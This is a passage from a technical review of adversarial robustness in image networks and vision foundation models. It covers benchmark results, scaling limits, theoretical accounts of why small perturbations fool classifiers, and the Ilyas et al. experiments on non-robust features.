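| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Best on the leaderboard | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Huang, Chen and Lin's best robust model | 76.30% | 56.42% |

The best CIFAR-10 network is only about one percentage point less accurate on unperturbed images than the standard model, but it is much larger and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. When Huang, Chen and Lin compared methods without synthetic images, plain adversarial training reached 84.62% accuracy on unperturbed images and 55.27% robust accuracy. The leaderboard's top entry dates from 2024, and progress since then seems slow. The best CIFAR-10 network that Huang, Chen and Lin trained in 2026 used 50 million synthetic images and reached 95.13% accuracy on unperturbed images and 72.03% robust accuracy. Their ImageNet network is medium-sized,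 so larger ones may do better than the figure in the table.

Each robust accuracy figure applies to one perturbation budget in one norm. The ImageNet network's robust accuracy was 67.48% at 2/255 in the maximum norm but 47.64% under a Euclidean budget of 2, which it had not been trained for. A second network kept 55.81% under the same Euclidean budget, although its robust accuracy at 4/255 in the maximum norm, 55.53%, was almost the same as the first network's.

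Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, object to equating robustness with accuracy under one particular attack, and propose a measure that needs no perturbed images. For each picture, they map where pixel changes would affect the loss most and calculate how well this map matches the picture's edges. They tested 38 networks, including vision-language models. In about 84% of the pairs they compared, the network with the better match also had the higher robust accuracy, compared with 50% expected by chance. The match dropped substantially when they shuffled the locations of the sensitive pixels. Stable networks thus tend to be sensitive along the outlines of things, as one would hope if their features track objects. But the evidence is only a correlation, and Wang and colleagues have no general theory of why it holds.

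### The predicted ceiling and the human study

The network at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. Then they fitted a formula to the results, which one can write as

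$$L(N,D,q)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+q)^{b}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+q)^{e}$$

L is a loss that combines performance on unperturbed and perturbed images. N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and q measures how far the statistics of the synthetic images are from those of real ones, with 0 for a perfect match. The other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the third does not, so a loss of E remains even with unlimited resources and perfect synthetic images. That loss corresponds to a maximum accuracy of about 90%.

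Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to the ceiling by scale alone would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. They conclude that further progress needs better training methods and architectures.

The formula also predicted the results for two sets of synthetic images that they had left out of the fit, so it is probably reliable near the conditions they tested. The ceiling is much less certain. Their largest training run used somewhat more than 10²¹ operations, so the estimate of 10³⁰ extrapolates almost a billionfold. It is also based on one family of networks and one training recipe, and another recipe could have a different E. Huang, Chen and Lin also suspect that image quality may not be the main reason synthetic images help, because there is evidence that they are easier to classify than real ones. If so, q may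 partly measure something other than image quality.

Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people perturbed images that had fooled their best network. In one example, a small photograph of a horse no longer looked like a horse to the participants. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of the images AutoAttack produces no longer fit their original label, which puts human accuracy on the test at about 90% too. A network that agreed with people on every image would get the same score. Part of the gap between 74% and 100% is therefore a fault in the test, because the benchmark keeps the original label after any change within 8/255, even if the change alters what the picture shows.

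The match between the two 90% figures is suggestive because the scaling law uses no human data, but it may be a coincidence, given the small study and the long extrapolation. The 10% figure may not apply to other tests. CIFAR-10 images have so few pixels that a change of 8/255 can alter an object's appearance more than it would in a large photograph. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite evidence that perturbations computed on robust models, as theirs were, fool people more easily than those computed on standard models.

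### Frozen features from broad pretraining

CLIP and DINO learned from far more varied images than any CIFAR-10 network, and their features work in many more domains. If features that work more broadly were also more stable, these should withstand small perturbations without adversarial training. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on frozen features with a perturbation limit of 3/255, well below the usual 8/255. The tests used the smallest DINOv2 model (DINOv2 preceded DINOv3) and SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. SigLIP supplies the visual features for PaliGemma, a system that describes pictures and answers questions about them. The table gives the result of the most damaging of three searches for perturbations.

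| Task | Features | Unperturbed | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects (accuracy) | DINOv2 | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Labelling every pixel (overlap) | DINOv2 | 79.3% | 10.5% |
| Finding photographs of the same landmark (average precision) | DINOv2 | 84.5% | 0.5% |
| Estimating depth (error, lower is better) | DINOv2 | 0.55 | 6.41 |
| Describing a picture (match with human captions) | SigLIP | 24.9 | 5.8 |
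| Answering yes-or-no questions (accuracy) | SigLIP | 95.9% | 71.0% |
| Answering questions about numbers (accuracy) | SigLIP | 72.7% | 32.4% |

The smaller losses on the questions don't show that SigLIP's features are more stable. The perturbations in those tests were designed only to push the visual features away from their original values, not to cause a wrong answer. A language model can also guess many answers from the question alone, especially to yes-or-no questions.

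Making the networks larger didn't make their features stable either. On the landmark task, Belousov and colleagues compared DINOv2 networks with 21, 86 and 300 million weights. Average precision on unperturbed photographs rose with size from 84.5% to 88.9%, but on perturbed photographs it stayed below 1.6% for all three networks.

The instability must be in the features themselves, and not just in a linear classifier that gives too much weight to the few unstable ones, because systems without such a classifier fail too. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) studied a system that detects faulty industrial products by comparing DINOv2's features for each patch of a photograph with stored features from a few photographs of sound products. The further a patch is from its nearest match, the more suspicious the system rates it.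 Perturbations of up to 8/255 made sound products look more suspicious than faulty ones. The landmark task also compares features directly, and performance on it collapsed at less than half that perturbation size.

Diffusion models are a more promising case because they learn to generate images by removing noise from pictures, which might also teach them to ignore small disturbances. An earlier proposal trained classifiers on frozen diffusion features and reported good robust accuracy, but the method added fresh random noise each time it classified an image. Huang, Chen and Lin found that its robust accuracy fell substantially once the test accounted for this randomness. Ignoring randomness had also inflated the scores of the early defences. The researchers then fixed the noise and trained a linear probe on the frozen features. The probe withstood very small perturbations better than a standard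 model did, but it fell well behind robust models at larger ones, so diffusion features still need robust training to compete.

A diffusion model's features are useful, however, when a network trains on perturbed images. Huang, Chen and Lin added a loss term that rewards the network for matching those features during this training. Without synthetic images, this raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.27% to 57.71%, and accuracy on unperturbed images from 84.62% to 89.18%. The diffusion model's training on noisy images doesn't explain the gain, because matching features from a classifier trained on equally noisy images gave lower robust accuracy than using no target features. Learning to reconstruct images apparently produces some features that classification alone does not, although they are only partly stable.

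### Ordinary changes such as compression and blur

A photograph on the web is far more likely to undergo compression than an attack. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, applied nine everyday changes to images and measured how far the features of CLIP and DINOv2 moved. They scaled each image's features to length 1 and found the smallest ball that contains the features of all the altered versions. With P(x, k) for image x altered at strength k, the ball's radius is

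$$R(x)=\min_{c}\;\max_{k}\;\big\|f(P(x,k))-c\big\|_2$$

where c is the centre of the ball. A radius of 0 means that the features don't move at all, and 1 is the worst possible value. For two networks of the same size and architecture, compression gave an average radius of 0.038 for DINOv2 and 0.084 for CLIP, but blur from poor focus gave 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP. Neither way of training was consistently more stable. Larger DINOv2 networks were more stable than smaller ones, while larger CLIP networks were mostly less stable.

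Liu and colleagues also measured the effect on ImageNet accuracy, averaged over several strengths of each change. CLIP classified the images from captions, and a larger DINOv2 network used a linear probe, so the two columns aren't comparable.

| Change | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% |
| Contrast | 67.3% | 86.4% |
| Random noise | 66.0% | 85.7% |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% |
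| Blur from poor focus | 60.1% | 82.2% |
| Blur as if through glass | 59.0% | 82.9% |

Liu and colleagues' description of the networks as generally non-robust on this evidence seems too harsh next to the results for worst-case perturbations. A strong blur changes many pixels by much more than 3/255 but lowers these networks' scores by less than ten points, while a perturbation of 3/255 chosen to cause mistakes reduces DINOv2's score to almost zero. Random noise raises some pixel values that would have to fall to cause a mistake and lowers others that would have to rise, so most of its effect cancels out. A score for ordinary noise is an average over changes that were not chosen to cause mistakes, so it can be high even when a harmful change exists for every image.

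The harmful changes can also be easy to disrupt. Belousov and colleagues blurred the perturbed pictures before passing them to DINOv2, and object-naming accuracy rose from 0% to 88.6% for perturbations from one of the three searches and from 0.4% to 69.7% for those from the strongest. This fits the idea that the damage comes from fine patterns that the blur removes. It doesn't show that DINOv2 with blur is stable, because a search designed for the combination might find other perturbations.

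### The cost of making CLIP stable

A little extra training can make a network's features more stable under one ordinary change, image compression. Liu and colleagues trained CLIP further on 20,000 ImageNet pictures and compressed copies of them, rewarding it for giving both versions similar features. Its features became more stable, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures hardly changed.

Stability under worst-case perturbations costs more. In 2022, Chengzhi Mao and colleagues trained CLIP's image network further on perturbed ImageNet pictures, so that each one still matched the caption for its category. This made the network more stable on other datasets as well, but it also drew the features towards ImageNet's categories and lowered accuracy on unperturbed images elsewhere. In 2024, Christian Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the captions with the original network's own features:

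$$\min_{\phi}\;\sum_{i}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(x_i+\delta)-\phi_{\text{CLIP}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

Here φ is the new image network and φ_CLIP is the original. The training needs no labels, and because the new features stay close to the old ones, systems built on CLIP can use them without being rebuilt. Schlarmann's method reduced accuracy on other datasets less than the caption method did, but the loss grew with a larger perturbation budget.

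The ImageNet results of Huang, Chen and Lin show roughly how much accuracy a network trained for one task loses when it is made robust. Their best robust model, which started from DINOv3's weights, reached 76.30% on unperturbed images, about ten points below the DINOv2 probe's 86.6%, though some of that difference is due to the DINOv2 network being much larger. Few developers accept such a loss in a general-purpose system, and Wang and colleagues note that image inputs remain a weak point of multimodal models.

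## Mathematical models of instability and transfer

When researchers make CLIP or an ImageNet classifier stable, it loses accuracy on ordinary images. The loss could come from shortcomings in current training methods, or it could be unavoidable with any method. Benchmarks can't show which is true, because they only test existing networks. A theorem can cover every possible network, but only for data simple enough to analyse, so its value depends on how closely that data resembles photographs.

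### Many tiny changes add up

Early explanations of adversarial perturbations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are unstable because they are too close to linear. A linear function just weights its inputs and adds them up. To push the total up, the method behind the panda picture raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the total changes by

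$$w^\top\eta=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon m n$$

As the number of inputs grows, the budget stays the same but the effect increases. For a photograph with 150,528 values, a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and a budget of 1/255, the total shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the total is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a waterbird, lowering it by that much cuts the classifier's confidence from 95% to about 5%. If the totals for waterbirds and land birds typically lie hundreds apart, the same shift makes no difference. A linear function with many inputs can therefore be unstable, but it need not be.

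Random changes, such as the ordinary noise that Liu and colleagues added to photographs, mostly cancel out. If all the weights in the example have the same size, random changes of 1/255 typically shift the total by only about 0.015. This explains why training on noisy images is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random changes, and it still misclassified 86.2% of digits with harmful perturbations, compared with 89.4% for a similar network with ordinary training. Training on the harmful perturbations lowered the error rate to 17.9%.

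The formula is exact for a classifier without hidden layers. Goodfellow and colleagues built one to tell threes from sevens, and a perturbation of a quarter of the pixel range raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. For deep networks the formula is an approximation, which *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested. Many deep networks divide the space of possible images into small regions, and the output is exactly linear within each region but changes slope at its edge. The path from an image to its perturbed copy crossed many regions, more than a path in a random direction did. If the formula were exact, both images would lie in the same region.

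The 2019 paper treats this as a refutation. This rules out exact linearity, but the slope may change only slightly at each crossing, and then small input changes would still add up. One straight step along the gradient often fools a deep network, which suggests that these changes frequently do add up. The linear account also allows for stable networks. Unlike a linear function, a deep network can stay flat around each training image and still give different images different outputs, if training finds the right weights.

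### A trade-off built into the data

The linear account doesn't explain why training would produce such exploitable weights. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a data distribution for which those weights give almost perfect ordinary accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

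$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

Each weak feature is a random number with variance 1 whose mean is shifted slightly towards the label. Suppose that p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1. A single weak feature has the right sign 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 has a standard deviation of 1/√900, or 1/30, so its mean of 0.1 is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A perturbation that can change each feature by up to 0.2 can move every weak feature's mean from 0.1 to −0.1, which puts the average three standard deviations on the wrong side. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.2 can't flip its sign.

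| Classifier uses | Unperturbed | Every feature shifted by 0.2 towards the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Average of 900 weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% |

Ilyas and colleagues would call the weak features useful but non-robust. Someone who cares only about ordinary accuracy should use them, however much data they collect.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved a bound for every possible classifier on this distribution. If its ordinary accuracy is a, then for any budget of at least 2η

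$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-a)$$

With p = 0.95 the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The 19 comes from a conflict between two groups of inputs. Let +1 stand for waterbirds and −1 for land birds. A shift of 2η gives a land bird's weak features the same distribution as a waterbird's. An input with waterbird-like weak features and a strong feature that points to a land bird could then be either an unperturbed waterbird whose strong feature is misleading (5% of waterbirds) or a perturbed land bird whose strong feature is correct (95% of land birds). The classifier has to give the same answer in both cases because the input is the same. Answering "land bird" raises robust accuracy by up to 19 points for each point of ordinary accuracy lost.

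How far this applies to photographs depends mostly on whether they also lack a stable feature that nearly always indicates the correct label. People recognise most objects despite small perturbations, which suggests that photographs often contain such a feature. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. They add that even where a perfect stable classifier exists, current networks may depend on fragile features and lose accuracy without them.

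In a test of the model on handwritten digits, linear classifiers with ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were weakly related to the label, while those with adversarial training gave such pixels none. The evidence from photographs is less direct. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that more accurate ones failed under smaller perturbations. Each halving of the error rate came with about the same reduction in the size of the perturbation needed to make a network fail. This fits the idea that the last few points of accuracy came from fragile features, but the networks also differed in architecture.

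The bound alone can't explain the low robust accuracies of current networks. It is strict only for a classifier whose ordinary accuracy exceeds p. The best robust model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has an ordinary accuracy of about 94% and a robust accuracy of 74%. If p were 0.95 for those pictures, the bound would allow a far higher robust accuracy, so most of the shortfall would have to come from something else, such as the training method or network size. Nobody knows what p is for photographs, or whether one number could describe them.

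The strong feature could also lie outside the object, such as the water background, for which p falls to about 0.5 in the museum photographs. A later theorem shows that adversarial training can increase reliance on such spurious features.

### Smooth fitting and the number of weights

Stability may also require larger networks. Fitting a curve through n points generally takes about n adjustable numbers. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that, under certain conditions, a smooth curve through those points requires about d times as many, where d is the number of input dimensions. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of Euclidean distance between two inputs. A small constant guarantees stability because a small perturbation can change the output only slightly.

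Take a network f with N weights and n training examples whose labels contain some noise of variance σ². If the average squared training error is below the noise level by an amount g, then with high probability and up to logarithmic factors

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{g}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{N}}$$

When N is close to n, the constant must be at least of order √d. Keeping it fixed as the problem grows requires about nd weights.

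The proof begins with a single smooth function chosen before anyone sees the data. Bubeck and Sellke assume isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes the outputs of any smooth function cluster tightly around their average. Such a function can't output +1 often and also output −1 often, so the probability that it matches n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²), where L is its Lipschitz constant. A network with N weights of reasonable size can compute roughly exp(N) noticeably different functions. For at least one of them to match the labels, N has to be at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the law that L must be at least about √(nd/N).

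This argument depends on random labels. If a simple smooth rule predicted every label perfectly, a small network could compute it. Labels such as "heron" are not random, so Bubeck and Sellke tentatively treat the difficult part of a real task as its noise. Their law also covers only the training examples, and it does not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise.

"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" acknowledges that its application to real data is speculative. Images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, so the paper replaces d with an estimated effective dimension. For 60,000 handwritten digits, this gives between one and ten million weights. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on those digits jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at around three million. For ImageNet, the estimate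 is 10 to 100 billion weights, well above the 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust models of the time.

That estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke assume very roughly 2,000 for ImageNet, but they also cite a published estimate of about 40. With 14 million images, the lower figure gives about 560 million weights, and robust models already had that many. The estimate also depends on the isoperimetry assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for general distributions, a number of weights proportional to n may be enough. The restriction to squared error seems less serious, because *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that later work has extended the law to common classification losses.

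Even where the law holds, it gives only the minimum size a network needs to be stable. A huge network can still be unstable, as the larger DINOv2 networks were. Also, a large Lipschitz constant means only that the function is steep somewhere, possibly far from any real photograph. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data and still have a tiny average slope.

### Superposition

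Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trace instability to superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. Suppose each feature i corresponds to a direction fᵢ in a layer, and its value aᵢ measures how strongly it is present. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. But most features are absent from most images, so a network can store many more than 20 features along directions that are nearly at right angles.

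The cost is interference. Reading off feature j also picks up part of every feature whose direction overlaps with it:

$$\text{interference in feature } j=\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,\langle f_i,f_j\rangle$$

On ordinary images only a few terms are nonzero, and the network can learn to ignore a small total. An attacker can choose a perturbation that raises many overlapping features at once. If 50 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with "heron" and each rises by 0.2, the heron feature rises by 1.0, even though the picture contains nothing new that resembles a heron. The next layer receives the altered values, and the attacker can use that layer's overlaps in the same way.

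Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They could count the stored features exactly, and they could control the packing because a network stores more features when they are rarer in its training data. Across 30 networks, those that packed in more features were generally more vulnerable to perturbations, except for a dip in vulnerability where features shared directions in opposite pairs. The effect also ran the other way, since networks trained adversarially stored fewer features per dimension. In the example they examined closely, the standard model had about twice the average interference of the adversarially trained one.

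The evidence from real networks is weaker, because nobody can directly set or count superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis took versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, with different amounts of adversarial training. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's values from a small number of active features, on each version. Reconstruction was better for more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis can't think of a cause other than reduced superposition, but a robust model's units might instead vary together more, perhaps because the model discards fine detail. That would also make their values easier to reconstruct.

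Superposition also can't be the only cause of instability. The classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues built for threes and sevens has no hidden layer where features could be superposed, yet a perturbation raised its error to 99%. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the instability comes from the data, so even a network with unlimited dimensions would face the trade-off between accuracy and stability. If superposition is the main cause in large image networks, a stable network would need more dimensions or fewer features, and might have to give up rare features that transfer well.

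### Adapting to many shifts requires a causal model

The models so far keep the training distribution fixed, so we can learn little from them about new domains. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a theorem about changes in that distribution. They count anything that chooses an output to get a good score as an agent, including an image classifier. A causal model consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and the probabilities of each effect given its causes. For the bird photographs, one arrow might run from species to plumage and others from species through habitat to background. With such a model, one can work out that moving a duck into a museum changes the background but not the plumage, which can't be determined from correlations alone.

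The theorem concerns an agent that does well after every local intervention (a change to one variable that doesn't depend on the others) and after every random mixture of such interventions. If the agent always makes the best possible decision, one can use its decisions to reconstruct the full causal model of everything that affects its score. If its score is always within a small margin of the best possible, one can reconstruct an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to that margin. The result holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions are finely tuned. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that someone with a good causal model can work out good decisions after any such intervention or mixture.

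The reconstruction works by finding where the agent switches answers. Suppose answer A is better by u under one intervention, and answer B is better by v under another. If the first intervention happens with probability q and the second happens otherwise, an agent given q should switch answers where qu = (1 − q)v. The value of q at that point gives the ratio of u to v. With enough mixtures of interventions, these ratios determine the probabilities and arrows in the causal model.

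A network trained on labelled photographs from a single domain can learn how labels and image properties are associated, but generally not which causes which. If it could still adapt to every shift in either, someone could work out the direction of causation from its answers, which is impossible when the training data doesn't determine that direction. So no training method can guarantee transfer to every such shift from one domain's data alone without further assumptions. Unlabelled images from the new domains can supply some of the missing information.

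The theorem takes the causal variables as given, so it doesn't directly cover features computed from pixels. It assumes that each variable has a finite number of values and that together they include every common cause. The proof doesn't show how a network should get from 150,528 pixel values to variables such as species and habitat. Richens and Everitt count adversarial robustness among the shifts that interventions can describe, but a perturbation that depends on the whole picture is a local intervention only if the whole picture is treated as one variable. In that case, the reconstructed causal model contains nothing about beaks or feathers.

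Richens and Everitt's premise is also far stronger than anything a benchmark has established, since it requires an agent to make near-optimal decisions after every intervention on every relevant variable, including hidden ones. They expect agents that can handle fewer shifts to encode part of the causal model, but they don't prove how much. Their conclusion is about the information in the agent's decisions, so it could hold for a network in which no single internal feature corresponds to a causal variable.

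### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth observes that people usually describe a part of the world using only the tiny fraction of information about it that matters far away. Someone across the lake who wants to know where a heron will land needs its position and direction of flight, not the arrangement of its feathers. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of cognitive systems arrive at approximately the same ones. If it is true, a network trained on enough data about the world should develop many features that people would recognise and that are useful in many domains.

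Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the hypothesis a mathematical core. Take two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and an unobserved quantity Λ that someone uses to explain them. They call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

Mediation means that once Λ is known, one part gives no further information about the other. Redundancy means that either part is enough to determine Λ. A standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. One can estimate it precisely from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the detailed motions in distant chunks are approximately independent.

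Suppose two observers make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different hidden quantities, each of which satisfies mediation. The first observer can be sure that her quantity is a function of the second observer's, whatever he has chosen, if and only if hers is a natural latent. Redundancy is sufficient because anything that can be learned from either part alone is shared between them, and his quantity must contain all the information they share. It is necessary because he could choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his quantity, so she must be able to compute hers from each.

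The theorem also covers real cases, which meet its conditions only approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The majority result in one batch almost always matches the majority in the other, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

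The choice of observables determines which quantities are natural. If X₁ and X₂ are two patches of a bird picture with the faint compression grid, each patch reveals the camera. A natural latent determines everything that both parts reveal separately, so any natural latent over those patches must include the camera along with any information about the bird. If X₁ and X₂ are instead photographs of the same bird by different cameras, they don't share the grid, so the latent doesn't include it. A feature can therefore satisfy the definition for one division of the data and still fail to transfer.

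Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner raised this dependence on the choice of variables in a 2023 critique of the earlier theory. Wentworth replied that physics provides a preferred way to divide the world into variables, because things mostly affect what is near them. The critics were not convinced, since physicists also find it natural to describe many particles by their common centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which mixes distant variables. The 2025 theorem assumes that the two observers already agree on the division, so it leaves the question open.

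Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the main results held only in infinite limits, that some central claims lacked proofs, and that few experiments had tested the hypothesis. The 2025 paper addresses the first objection by giving error bounds for finite systems. Wentworth and Lorell cite signs that separately trained networks develop similar representations, but the similarity could have other causes, including similar training data.

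For image features, the critics' most important point is that the theory concerns information and not how a system stores it. Two quantities can contain the same information even if no feasible computation converts one into the other, as with a message and its encrypted version. A linear probe might therefore find nothing in a network that, by the theorem, contains the right natural latent. Similarly, redundancy guarantees that some function recovers Λ from each part of the picture, but the function's output may change abruptly when every pixel changes slightly. A natural latent can therefore give rise to a non-robust feature even if it can be recovered from half the picture.

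## Experiments on predictive features that people cannot see

Tsipras and colleagues generated data from a formula in which hundreds of faint features together predict the label almost perfectly, but one small perturbation makes them all favor the wrong label. Because the data are artificial, the result doesn't show whether photographs contain such features. Ilyas and colleagues looked for them in real images.

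A perturbation that makes a network label a cat as a deer could work in two ways. It might exploit a fault in that network, such as a large weight on a pattern that has nothing to do with deer. Or it might add a faint pattern that real photographs of deer also contain and that the network uses to recognise them. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a later reply to critics by the same researchers, discusses both possibilities. If perturbations only exploit faults, better training could remove the faults and leave a network that is both accurate and stable. If they exploit useful patterns, the patterns that help make the network accurate also make it unstable.

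Training a second network can show whether the faint pattern is really correlated with deer. If it is, the network should be able to learn to recognise deer from the perturbations alone.

### Rebuilding images from a network's features

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to build a training set without non-robust features. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 and took its representation g, the values in its second-to-last layer. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and changed its pixels in a thousand small steps until its representation nearly matched that of x:

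$$\min_{x_r}\;\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

This procedure is a form of feature inversion, which works backwards from feature values to pixels. The finished image x_r gets the label of x. Suppose x shows a frog and the random starting image shows a truck. In x_r, the features that the robust model uses have the values they had for the frog, while the features it doesn't use should still have their values from the truck image. Because the starting images are random, these unused features don't predict the label on average. Ilyas and colleagues had to assume that the search doesn't change the unused features, since they could not list them.

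They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard model's representation.

| Training | Unperturbed | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
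| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from the robust model | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from the standard model | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.49% to 48.20%, so instability can't come entirely from the architecture or from ordinary training. But the new network was much less stable than the robust model used to rebuild its training images. Part of the gap is overfitting, since at the smaller budget a network trained this way had a robust accuracy of 77% on its training images and 62% on new images rebuilt in the same way. Accuracy fell further, to about 48%, on the original test images because rebuilt images differ from real ones.

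The control used images rebuilt from the standard model. These mostly look like their starting images, so a picture labelled "frog" may look like a truck. A network trained on them still labelled 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly. New networks with other architectures gave similar results, so the images did not simply encode the first network's weights.

### Learning about deer from pictures of cats

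The second construction isolates the perturbation more strictly. Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a target category, and searched for a perturbation with a Euclidean length of at most 0.5 that made a standard model classify the image as the target. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, changes each value by about 2/255. They gave each perturbed image the target's label, trained a new network on these relabeled images, and tested it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

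In one version, the researchers chose the targets at random. In the other, each category's target was the next one in the list, so they perturbed every cat image towards "deer" and labelled it "deer". They also ran both versions on ImageNet photographs sorted into nine groups of animals.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
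| Perturbed, each category moved to the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A person who learned the labels from the shifted CIFAR-10 set would call cats "deer" and get every ordinary test picture wrong. The network correctly labelled 43.7% of test pictures, compared with 10% for guessing, even though it had never trained on a picture of a deer labelled "deer". Only the perturbations connected the labels with the right animals and vehicles, because everything people could see in the training pictures was paired with a wrong label.

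A network that had learned from the visible objects would give the shifted label, and Ilyas and colleagues found that their network did so for 16.2% of test pictures. When they instead computed the perturbations with a robust model, the new network gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time and the correct one only 5.8% of the time. A small perturbation therefore teaches a network the right categories only if it comes from a network that uses non-robust features.

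The patterns also worked on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that Recht's group collected. The network trained on shifted labels scored 44% on it, and the one trained on random targets scored 55%. The new pictures came from the same large pool of web images as CIFAR-10, so this is only modest evidence of transfer.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that ears and tails are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. On this view, "non-robust" describes a mismatch with a human choice about which changes count as small. They work this out for two categories whose images follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the images vary in each direction. The best classifier weights the pixels by

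$$w=\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

If images hardly vary in some direction, even a slight shift in that direction is strong evidence about the category, so the classifier gives it a large weight. A limit on the Euclidean size of a change is the same in every direction, so an attacker can stay within it and still change the image in the directions where the classifier is most sensitive.

### Whether visible features leak into the perturbations

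The journal Distill invited other researchers to comment on these experiments and published the comments and replies in August 2019. Its overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), reports that two initially sceptical commenters independently rebuilt the relabelled datasets and reproduced the effect. It also reports that no attempt at replication failed, and the dispute was about how to interpret the results.

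One worry was that the new networks might be learning from ordinary visible features. Suppose a stable feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can change it by at most 0.1. With random targets, the feature is at first unrelated to the new labels. But perturbations towards "cat" raise it by 0.1 and those towards "dog" lower it by 0.1, so its average becomes 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for those labelled "dog". A network could learn the right association from that difference, even though no perturbation is strong enough to change the feature's sign.

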